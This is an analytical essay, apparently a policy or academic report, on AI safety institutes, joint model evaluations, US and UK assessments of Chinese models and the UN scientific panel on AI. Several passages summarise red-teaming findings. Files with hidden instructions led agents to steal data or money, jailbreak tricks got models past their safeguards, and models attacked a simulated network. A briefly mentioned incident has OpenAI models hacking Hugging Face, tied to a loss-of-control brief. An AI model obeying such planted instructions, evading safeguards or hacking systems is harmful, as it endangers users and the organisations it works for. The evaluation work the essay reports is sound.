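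Ministers from two countries wrote forewords to the second edition, published in 2026, and they see its purpose differently. Britain's Kanishka Narayan hopes shared understanding will build trust, encourage people to adopt AI and bring prosperity. India's Ashwini Vaishnaw closely ties safety in poorer countries to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. Following consultation, this edition covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and drops the first edition's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The narrower scope leaves room for the UN's scientific panel but moves the report further from the questions Vaishnaw raises.

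### Three joint tests

The ten institutes that have taken part in the network's tests come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. None is from China, and Germany was represented only through the EU's AI Office. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

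| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (hacking) |
| Subject | How testing methods affect results | Safeguards in different languages | AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks |
| Languages | Several, including Swahili and Yoruba | Ten | Nine for fraud and data leaks |

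For the first test, the institutes ran a model on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes mainly wanted to see how differences in method changed the results.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, much larger test, in which the institutes put 699 prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Another AI model judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked its judgments. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but both models stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models avoided blunt refusals, which speakers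 might find rude, so a scorer who looked only for a clear "no" could misjudge the answers.

The July 2025 test gave agents 156 tasks in each language. Some asked openly for something harmful, such as a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. A low pass rate could mean that an agent was dangerous, too cautious or incompetent, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task and, on some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. In English, agents mishandled about 30% of the innocent tasks.

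### What changed when other institutes ran the test

The exercises contain less independent repetition than the word "joint" suggests. In the second test, Singapore ran all ten languages, while Australia repeated the Mandarin part and Japan the Japanese part, each with a slightly different computing setup. In the third, France used another model and rewrote the AI judge's instructions, while South Korea changed the settings and the size of the models. South Korea found that adjusting the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are, made no significant difference. Larger models were generally safer, but one did worse than its smaller version on fraud, possibly because the judge had mislabelled some answers. These experiments help testers improve their methods, but they are weak evidence that two institutes would get the same score for the same model.

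Much of the disagreement was over how to grade what the models had done. In the third test, one AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. In some cases an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Human reviewers failed it for going along with part of the request, while some AI judges passed it because the harm was never completed. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other. They had to decide, for instance, whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. More testing can't answer that, because it depends on what people expect of doctors and of privacy. The institutes discussed such cases and tried to agree on common rules, so part of the agreement in the final numbers came from negotiation.

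Some institutes had more influence over the results than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews each member's published role. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third test and analysed the Kiswahili results in both later tests, but the records don't show that it ran a model. Canada's position was similar, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the difference. The records can't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

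The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most Telugu and Hindi speakers live, had no institute in the network's tests. The people best placed to notice the judges' mistakes in these languages had little or no control over the scoring tools. Kenya's institute can put its name to the findings, but it may not be able to rerun the test if Kenyans doubt them.

Adan and colleagues found no joint test after July 2025. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has moved towards written guidance, such as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which came out around a July meeting in Seoul. The United States skipped the third test but remains in the network, and NIST announced one of the network's lists of good practices. Agreeing on how to test is politically easier than agreeing on a verdict about a particular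 company's model.

### American scores for Chinese models

CAISI has published several such verdicts on Chinese models. The first came in September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey an attacker's hidden instructions.

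The same announcement quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the independent developer Hartford replied that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data, and accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare. Hartford has a point about Lutnick, who warned against foreign AI in general on the basis of a test of three models. The objection to the measurements is weaker, because a model that obeys an attacker is a problem for its users even if its developer meant no harm.

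By 2026 DeepSeek and CAISI also disagreed about how good the models were. According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek's own results put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old. CAISI found it about eight months behind.

CAISI treats models like students and tasks like exam questions. It assumes that a model's probability of solving a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, following an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when the two are equal. It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

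DeepSeek and CAISI may both have reported their scores accurately, because the gap between the models depends heavily on the test. On a set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On PortBench, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, they got 44% and 78%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which guards against picking tests that make a Chinese model look bad. But it built PortBench itself and keeps it private, so DeepSeek can't check whether the test is fair. CAISI also gave equal weight to five fields, including hacking and mathematics, and different weights could produce a different lag.

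CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is more even-handed in tone. It presents the Chinese developer's claims alongside CAISI's results and calls the model's safeguards and security "mixed". Publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

### Kimi K3, tested by two governments

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, despite the reported pause on CAISI's publications, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

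ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, scores how far a model gets towards taking control using 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2 had given that model 21.4% on the same benchmark, so even one agency's scores can differ between publications.

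The second test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which Britain had tested Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which shows that it can do so but not how often. The true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

To measure the full ability of the American models, the testers had switched off some safeguards that are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking, and Moonshot was about to let anyone download it. A weaker model that anyone can run may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one with working safeguards, and a ranking by ability doesn't show this.

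China's government responded to a different complaint from US officials, who had accused Moonshot of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and talked of sanctions. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* describes the commerce ministry's statement as Beijing's first direct response to the accusations about Kimi K3. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that the practice was widespread in both countries. It called the American threats a form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). In September the foreign ministry rejected a US intelligence advisory on distillation as smears, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

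These statements do not dispute the hacking scores. Chinese officials may accept them, but sanctions were the more urgent problem, and a government has little to gain from arguing that its country's model is better at breaking into networks than the scores indicate. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to dispute the ExploitBench part of the assessment could repeat it, because both the benchmark and Kimi K3's weights are public.

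### The same numbers, different conclusions

News coverage of the Kimi K3 assessment differed in emphasis from the start, even between accurate headlines. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* is a warning, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* could reassure an American reader.

The two institutes that ran the test also tend to draw different comparisons. CAISI's charts plot American models against Chinese ones, so they mainly show which country is ahead. Britain's institute separately compared downloadable models with closed ones and found that the gap in hacking ability had shrunk in 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). This comparison indicates how soon dangerous abilities become available to everyone. Both institutes cover GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but CAISI presents them as evidence of an American lead,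 while Britain's institute presents them as evidence that the danger is spreading.

Policy advice diverges further. The June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) treated CAISI's DeepSeek findings as a warning to businesses. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that if the United States tightens restrictions on Chinese AI, Britain should not follow, because British start-ups depend on cheap downloadable models. Someone could accept the test scores and hold either position, since the two differ over who should bear the cost of a ban and how much a country should worry about relying on Chinese technology.

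A common measurement would help least with political content. CAISI also scores how often models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points. It found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of them when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. A change that improved the model's CAISI score could make it fail China's own test of political content. Evidence can show that a particular talking point is false, but the American and Chinese governments would still want opposite things from the chatbot.

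The United States and China have more in common on hacking, since neither wants strangers to use a free model to break into its companies' networks. American and Chinese testers could plausibly agree that Kimi K3 reached step 17, but they would still have to agree on which step is too far, and neither the report nor the joint tests set that limit.

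## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

One government originally commissioned the International AI Safety Report. The United Nations General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, has since set up a second assessment by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 experts publish their findings without asking governments to approve them. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report, also co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

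### How the panel works

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, calls for one summary report a year and lets the panel add "thematic briefs" whenever it thinks them necessary. The panel assesses existing research rather than doing its own. Its annual report can't cover military uses of AI and should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording close to the climate panel's.

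Members join in four steps.

1. **Open call.** The UN Secretary-General publishes criteria and invites applications. The first call, in autumn 2025, drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The work is unpaid.
2. **Disclosure.** Candidates declare any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality. Those who become members have to keep declaring such interests.
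3. **Shortlist.** The Secretary-General recommends 40 people for their expertise, with a balance of disciplines, regions and genders. He gives "due consideration" to governments' nominations. At most two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve.
4. **Appointment.** The General Assembly appoints the members for three years.

The first panel has 19 women and 21 men, from all five of the UN's regional groups. The United States, China and Germany have two members each. Britain has one, Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online. Members do not always work in their country of nationality, and those listed under Senegal, Iran and Saint Kitts and Nevis all teach at American universities.

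The AI panel has no equivalent of the climate panel's line-by-line approval, and the UN says it does not review or approve the panel's findings. Governments have other kinds of influence. They appoint the members, can question the co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year, and may decide in 2027 whether the panel continues in its present form. Some also fund it.

### The argument over a link to governments

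Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations how governments arrived at this design. The developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and more say in nominating experts. The global North, he writes, "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Oweke took part in the dispute, so a northern negotiator might describe it differently. By his account, though, developing countries asked for much less than the power to approve text.

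Negotiators had reached a fourth revision by mid-July 2025. Outsiders proposed compromises. For example, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested that a separate advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. The final resolution includes neither this council nor the link that developing countries wanted. It also doesn't explain how the panel should set its rules of procedure. At the climate and biodiversity panels, an assembly of member states decides such rules. Oweke says governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, which leaves the AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to work out the rules.

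Oweke presents the problem as a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. It could also be a dispute over what makes expertise credible. On one view, experts deserve trust when they answer, at least loosely, to the governments of the countries they describe. Indian ministers said something similar about the climate panel after its error over the Himalayan glaciers. On the other view, any contact with governments makes the findings suspect, which is closer to the American ideal of a "view from nowhere". This reading is an inference from Jasanoff's work, and Oweke does not argue it.

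A good reason to doubt this is that the northern governments that opposed any link to this panel have spent decades approving the climate panel's summaries, so they can't object to government involvement in principle. They may have learned from the climate panel's delays, or worried about which governments would use the link. Interests could explain the dispute too. American companies build many of the leading models, and developing countries had few other ways to influence a debate that mostly takes place elsewhere.

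Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies and of the UN itself. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for mandates and donors' money, so governments wanted them to provide only administrative and logistical help. They were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but that office now coordinates it, with staff from other agencies. The first report lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies and three people from the United Nations University who helped with editing and drafting. Those three answered to the panel on content, but UN staff were still more closely involved with the text than governments seem to have intended.

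### The vote on the members

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members. The list passed by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and another 72 countries did not vote. America's allies supported the list, as did China and Russia. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, records the following reasons.

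| Speaker | Main point |
| --- | --- |
| United States | The panel is a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, and the UN should not try to regulate or stifle a strategic technology |
| United Kingdom | The panel needs public trust in its independence, rigour and diversity of views, and should publish its operating procedures |
| European Union | Scientific excellence and independence are essential to the panel's legitimacy |
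| China | The panel should treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development |
| Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries | Developing countries need fair inclusion in shaping AI governance |
| Ukraine | The Russian member's links to state institutions, including a large bank, may be a conflict of interest |

The American delegate, Lovelace, also said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported. She complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The UN could answer that complaint by publishing how it reduced 2,600 applicants to 40, but it has no comparable answer to her objection about who should have power over AI. The panel can't make rules, so the United States would cede little authority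 to it, though other governments may use its findings to write rules that American companies would have to follow.

Britain's delegate asked the panel's members to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China and the developing countries cared less about procedure than about who would benefit. Iran, for example, wanted developing countries to have "impartial scientific guidance". Mexico praised the balance of regions and disciplines, and regretted that anyone had called a vote on the whole list.

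Cyprus's statement for the EU covered Germany, and the summary contains no separate German statement. Germany has given the panel money, which suggests more support than its silence in the debate does. The summary also records no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia. All these speeches date from before the panel had published anything, so they show only what governments expected of it.

### A report in three months

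The panel first met in March 2026, met for three days in Madrid in April, and held more than 60 online meetings. It published its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN conference in Geneva five days later. The climate panel would have taken years to complete the same steps. The report's account of the process mentions no outside review of the draft, and the report is described as a basis for wider consultation with other experts (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

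The report covers seven domains.

| Domain | One of the findings |
| --- | --- |
| AI science and its likely course | Methods for testing AI are falling behind its abilities |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI built for a specific task brings measurable benefits where local services and trained staff can make use of it |
| The economy | Faster work on individual tasks may not add up to faster growth for a whole country |
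| Security, systems and the environment | Hidden instructions tricked coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | In persuasion experiments, models' false claims were as persuasive as true ones |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | AI serves most of the world's 7,000 or more languages badly |
| Management, governance and reliability | More than 40 kinds of governance instrument exist, but people rarely measure whether they work |

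The scope is much wider than that of the latest International AI Safety Report. The panel also covers at length what developing countries asked for. It reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. In one example of poor language coverage, a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

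The two assessments are not fully independent. They share a chair, and the UN panel takes one of its main ideas, the "evidence dilemma", from the safety report. The dilemma is that governments need good evidence before they act on AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The appearance of this warning in both reports therefore doesn't amount to two separate findings.

The panel also goes beyond describing evidence. It writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action", that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and that a UN-based platform is "one promising option" for continuing talks between governments and developers. These recommendations are fairly mild, but the last one favours the UN, which hosts the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres went further at the launch and told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026).

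China's state news agency, Xinhua, relayed the panel's press release, including Bengio's warning about deceptive AI, without comment in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This suggests that officials did not object to people reading it, but gives little indication of whether they agreed with it.

### How the report shows disagreement

The panel describes its task as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreement, and its report does this for the research it covers. On jobs, it compares an American study with Danish data. The American study found that employment fell by about 15% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while the Danish data show almost no effect. On growth, the report gives forecasts that range from under 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines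 take over nearly all work, and explains that they rest on different assumptions. A closing section lists seven subjects on which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, such as how far AI would help someone start a pandemic.

Disagreement among the 40 members is much harder to see. A disclaimer calls the text a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point. The text has no signed dissents of the kind found in a German inquiry commission's report, and readers can't tell which points anyone disputed. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that this obscures differences that the panel exists to show. They want the panel to explain how much agreement counts as consensus, what happens to minority views, and how strong the evidence is for each conclusion. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed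 the panel, so the criticism comes partly from someone who wanted it to exist.

Some of the missing detail may be due to the deadline. Forty people who had mostly never worked together had three months to write about nearly every effect of AI, and negotiating dissents takes time. A short deadline won't explain similar gaps in the next annual report, which the panel plans to publish for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

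Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel for relying on figures from developers and organisations close to them, even though it warns that developers design many of the safety tests for their own models. This criticism is fair for the section on hacking, which draws heavily on Anthropic's account of its own model. It is less fair for the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, because that comes from METR, an outside evaluator. A further complaint, that the report stresses catastrophic risk at the expense of everyday harms, is hard to reconcile with the space it gives to children, languages and human rights. But the panel doesn't explain how it chose or ranked its subjects, so readers can't check whether the balance was deliberate.

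### Briefs within weeks

The thematic briefs are meant for events that can't wait for an annual report. The panel published the first on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly, according to the accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

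Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The UN uses the word "unedited" for documents that its editors haven't finished with, whatever review the content has had, so the word isn't proof of less scrutiny. The larger problem is that the founding resolution sets no review procedure for either kind of document. A brief on a recent event also relies on what the companies involved have disclosed so far. The panel limited this risk by separating what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and by declining to predict a severe loss of control. If new facts emerge, the panel can revise a brief far more quickly than governments could renegotiate an approved summary.

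### Members who work for technology companies

Governments wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, but Oweke points out that four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists them as Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce.

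The selection rules did not prevent this. The four are listed under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so none of them counts towards the limit of two Americans. The limit on shared employers applies to each company separately, so a panel could in theory include two people from each of 20 companies. Other members have ties to companies outside the United States. The Russian member is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank that develops AI, and one of the Chinese members founded Alibaba's cloud business, though he now runs a research laboratory.

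The UN requires all members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests. As UN experts, they have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. These rules would stop a company from telling its employee what to write, but they don't address the possibility that someone who works for Google sees AI much as Google does or hesitates to criticise it. The four members who work for companies can't outvote the other 36, and they may understand how companies build and test models better than most of their colleagues. The EU's scientific panel nevertheless excludes people who work for AI developers.

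Unlike the EU, the UN panel had not published its experts' declarations of interest when Tucker and colleagues wrote in July. They found no evidence that companies had captured the panel, but argued that outsiders need to see the declarations to judge for themselves. They also recommended a standing committee on conflicts of interest and rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion. Such rules might, for instance, prevent a Meta employee from drafting the passage on open models, since Meta has released such models.

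Funding raises a similar problem. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and encouraged voluntary donations for the rest. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but doesn't state how much each gave or on what conditions. Spain also hosted the Madrid meeting. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that three rich countries and such a fund support a body that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries. They suggest pooling contributions so that no donor can be linked to a particular piece of work.

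### A definition without makers

The panel defines AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this definition leaves out the people who make the systems. He compares it with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD described AI as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The EU's AI Act restored "designed" but not the human objectives, and the UN panel's definition mentions neither design nor objectives.

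Salvaggio thinks the panel was trying to be neutral and ended up taking a political position. Describing AI as learning from "experience" makes its behaviour seem to come from the system itself, not from a company that chose the data and the goals. He attributes this partly to Bengio, whose work focuses on systems that act in ways their designers didn't expect. In Jasanoff's terms, the panel was aiming for a view from nowhere, and Salvaggio objects that such a view hides who is responsible.

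A definition of a technology doesn't have to mention its makers, any more than a definition of a car has to mention carmakers. Elsewhere in the report, the panel writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and releases, and that the main causes of harm are "design and deployment decisions". Salvaggio himself quotes the passage about harm and treats it as a sensible point that the definition undermines. His objection is therefore stronger against the definition than against the report as a whole. The objection still matters because lawmakers often borrow definitions without the text that follows them, as the EU did when it adapted the OECD's.

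## How well national styles explain the designs

Jasanoff's work gives predictions only for the United States, Britain and Germany, so for the EU and China the table records only what governments have built.

| Question | Place | Expected | Found | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose word counts? | United States | Leading technical experts | NIST scientists, then the NSA's director and other senior officials | Fit until June 2026, then misfit |
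| | Britain | People with a record of public service | A former GCHQ official, with many recruits from AI companies | Partial fit |
| | Germany | Representatives of every relevant side | Politicians, experts and interest groups on the inquiry commission; two federal agencies at the institute | Commission fits, institute doesn't |
| | EU | No prediction | Commission officials, advised by experts chosen for skill and nationality | – |
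| | China | No prediction | Academicians, elite professors and state institutes | – |
| How does the body show a claim is true? | United States | Published scores and methods | Public reports on named models, then mostly unpublished tests | Fit until June 2026, then misfit |
| | Britain | Concrete demonstrations | A simulated break-in, alongside scores | Fit |
| | Germany | Reasoning that others can retrace | A long report from the commission | Commission fits; evidence missing for the institute |
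| | EU | No prediction | Written reasons, and documents demanded from developers | – |
| | China | No prediction | Standard tests, often without the models' names | – |
| Who ends a dispute? | United States | A committee, agency or court, after open argument | The NSA's director, with little room for challenge | Partial fit |
| | Britain | A trusted person or official inquiry | AISI reports and MPs inquire, but the developer decides on release | Partial fit |
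| | Germany | An inclusive group that agrees on a text | The commission did this, with signed dissents | Commission fits; evidence missing for the institute |
| | EU | No prediction | The Commission, then the EU's courts | – |
| | China | No prediction | Usually the internet regulator | – |
| What can the public see? | United States | Methods, results and arguments | Draft guidance, but not the testing framework | Fit until June 2026, then misfit |
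| | Britain | Findings more than deliberations | Results, but not transcripts or access terms | Fit |
| | Germany | Mandate and members, but little of the discussion | True of the commission; a secret council founded the institute | Commission fits, institute doesn't |
| | EU | No prediction | Experts' names, interests and most opinions, but not necessarily their votes | – |
| | China | No prediction | Finished standards, but not the disagreements behind them | – |

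The theory explains the British design best and the American design worst. It predicts a more open body in the United States than in Britain, but by late 2026 the British institute was more open.

The German result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jasanoff had already used a similar inquiry commission as evidence for her account of Germany. The security institute is a better test. Its design differs from what the national style predicts on two of the four questions, and it is too new to judge on the other two.

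The theory of national styles predicts complaints about AI safety bodies better than it predicts their designs. American critics sued for documents and proposed separating the people who measure from the people who decide. British MPs objected to a public official's job at an AI company. But German unions have hardly asked for a seat at the institute, which is odd if Germans expect every side to have one. Most of the complaints also come from politicians and campaigners, and people out of power ask for openness nearly everywhere, so the complaints may not reflect national styles.

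### What else could explain the designs

Copying explains why so many of these bodies look alike. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* puts the British, American and Japanese institutes in one group. Each is a technical body inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. A theory of national styles would predict three rather different bodies. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, trace the model to a taskforce that Britain set up in April 2023. Copying also explains why Germany announced an institute on the British model, even though a small technical office fits the German pattern poorly.

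Governments copied the tasks but chose host institutions according to local circumstances. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* describes the body Britain built as a "startup within government". The United States used a measurement laboratory, and Germany used two agencies with regulatory powers. National habits could explain part of these choices, but each government may simply have used the institutions it had.

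Where AI companies are based explains some of the politics of access. The White House could ask OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers because both companies are American. The EU mostly regulates foreign developers, so strict rules burden its own industry less. But China has many leading developers and still makes them register public chatbots with the internet regulator. Having companies at home therefore gives a government influence but doesn't determine how the government will use it.

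Security concerns best explain the general direction of the designs. Britain renamed its institute and drew it closer to the security agencies, Germany's National Security Council founded an institute, and the United States gave the NSA a leading role. Three countries with supposedly different styles all gave security bodies a larger role within about 18 months, as AI models got better at hacking.

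Security concerns explain the gap between Britain and America less well. AISI published its results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about two months before the press reported that the White House had told CAISI to pause its reports. Both governments knew about the same model and danger. National style doesn't explain the gap either, since it predicts that the American body would publish more than the British one.

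Politics is the remaining explanation. The Centre for Future Generations warned in 2024 that elections could change these bodies' priorities and that the American institute's yearly funding made it vulnerable. The change of government explains well why the American institute was renamed CAISI and given a new mission in 2025, but it explains the timing of the secrecy less well, because CAISI kept publishing for more than a year after Donald Trump returned to office. The secrecy most likely resulted from a security scare under an administration already inclined to keep control of the subject in the White House. Britain's institute, by contrast, kept publishing under Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham.

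Existing legal powers explain the design of the EU's AI Office almost completely. The Centre for Future Generations calls the Office an outlier because the Commission designed it to carry out the AI Act and only later gave it the duties of a safety institute. More than 100 days after its launch, the Office still had no chief scientist and no head for its AI safety unit, while the British institute had hired leading researchers within 81 days. China's internet regulator likewise makes the final decisions on chatbots because it already controls their registration.

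*The History of Precaution* (2013), by the legal scholar Noga Morag-Levine in The Regulatory Review, offers a historical explanation for why Europe had such a law and the United States didn't. In the 19th century, English common law gave judges the final say on whether a public health measure was reasonable, while in the continental tradition the state could act at its discretion even when the evidence of harm was uncertain. The AI Act fits the continental tradition because it imposes extra duties once a model's training passes a set amount of computing, without proof that the model has hurt anyone. The American order fits the common law tradition badly because it leaves judges almost nothing to review.

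### Does the theory turn countries into stereotypes?

Several scholars doubt that countries have stable ways of handling risk. David Vogel found in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that American health, safety and environmental rules were stricter than Europe's from 1960 to 1990, after which Europe's were stricter. This partly revised his earlier argument for distinct national styles of regulation.

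Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, don't think there was a general reversal. They compared how early and how strictly the United States and Europe regulated 100 representative risks between 1970 and 2004. For about a third of the risks, the two sides were equally cautious throughout. For another fifth, one side was always more cautious, the United States about as often as Europe. For the rest, relative caution changed, slightly more often towards greater European caution, but the two sides completely swapped positions on only 5%.

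In *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, Wiener and Rogers (2002) criticise scholars for generalising from famous disputes. Europe looks cautious on GM food, but the United States was stricter about mad cow disease, including in donated blood. Wiener and Rogers tried five explanations, among them political systems, legal systems and trade protection. None accounted for the whole pattern, and they concluded that the particular risk mattered more than the country.

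Jasanoff has a good reply: her theory concerns how governments justify decisions and only indirectly how strict those decisions are. She writes in *Epistemic Subsidiarity* that the "how" of risk governance deserves respect, not merely the "what". Morag-Levine similarly argues against Vogel and Wiener that legal traditions affect who may decide and how far courts defer, so counting strict rules can't show that traditions are irrelevant.

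The reply doesn't fully answer the complaint about famous cases. Jasanoff's best-known examples are GM crops, embryo research, BSE and climate change, all of which caused unusual public arguments. Countries may reason much more alike about the hundreds of risks that never reach the newspapers. Advanced AI has become a contested subject too, which makes her examples more relevant, though many of the tests these institutes run are routine.

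Jasanoff calls civic epistemologies "stylized" in her definition, and she says her three climate cases show national differences "in almost ideal-typical fashion". An ideal type is a deliberately simplified picture that helps a researcher notice where reality departs from it. As an ideal type, the American column is useful because it helps readers notice that CAISI stopped matching it. But readers may mistake it for a description of Americans, which would make it a stereotype.

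### Explaining after the event

A theory with six dimensions can fit almost any outcome. A defender of the theory can explain away the American turn to secrecy, for example, by saying that national security has always had separate rules. That may well be true, but nobody could have used it to predict that AI testing would come under those rules.

Comparing countries limits this freedom somewhat, because an account of Britain has to fit Britain better than it fits Germany. Jasanoff calls comparison one of the most powerful ways to bring a country's public reasoning to light. The predictions in the table also come from work she published long before any of these institutes existed, and several of the predictions failed. The test is weaker in its choice of facts, since someone who gave more weight to Britain's hacking scores than to its simulated break-in would rate its institute as more American.

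### Change and division within a country

*Comparative Covid Response* (Jasanoff, Stephen Hilgartner and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 60 researchers to compare policy in 16 countries facing the same pressure, the COVID-19 pandemic. In *A Stress Test for Politics* (Verfassungsblog, 2021), Jasanoff and Hilgartner argue that each country's ways of reasoning in public have been stable enough to help define its political culture.

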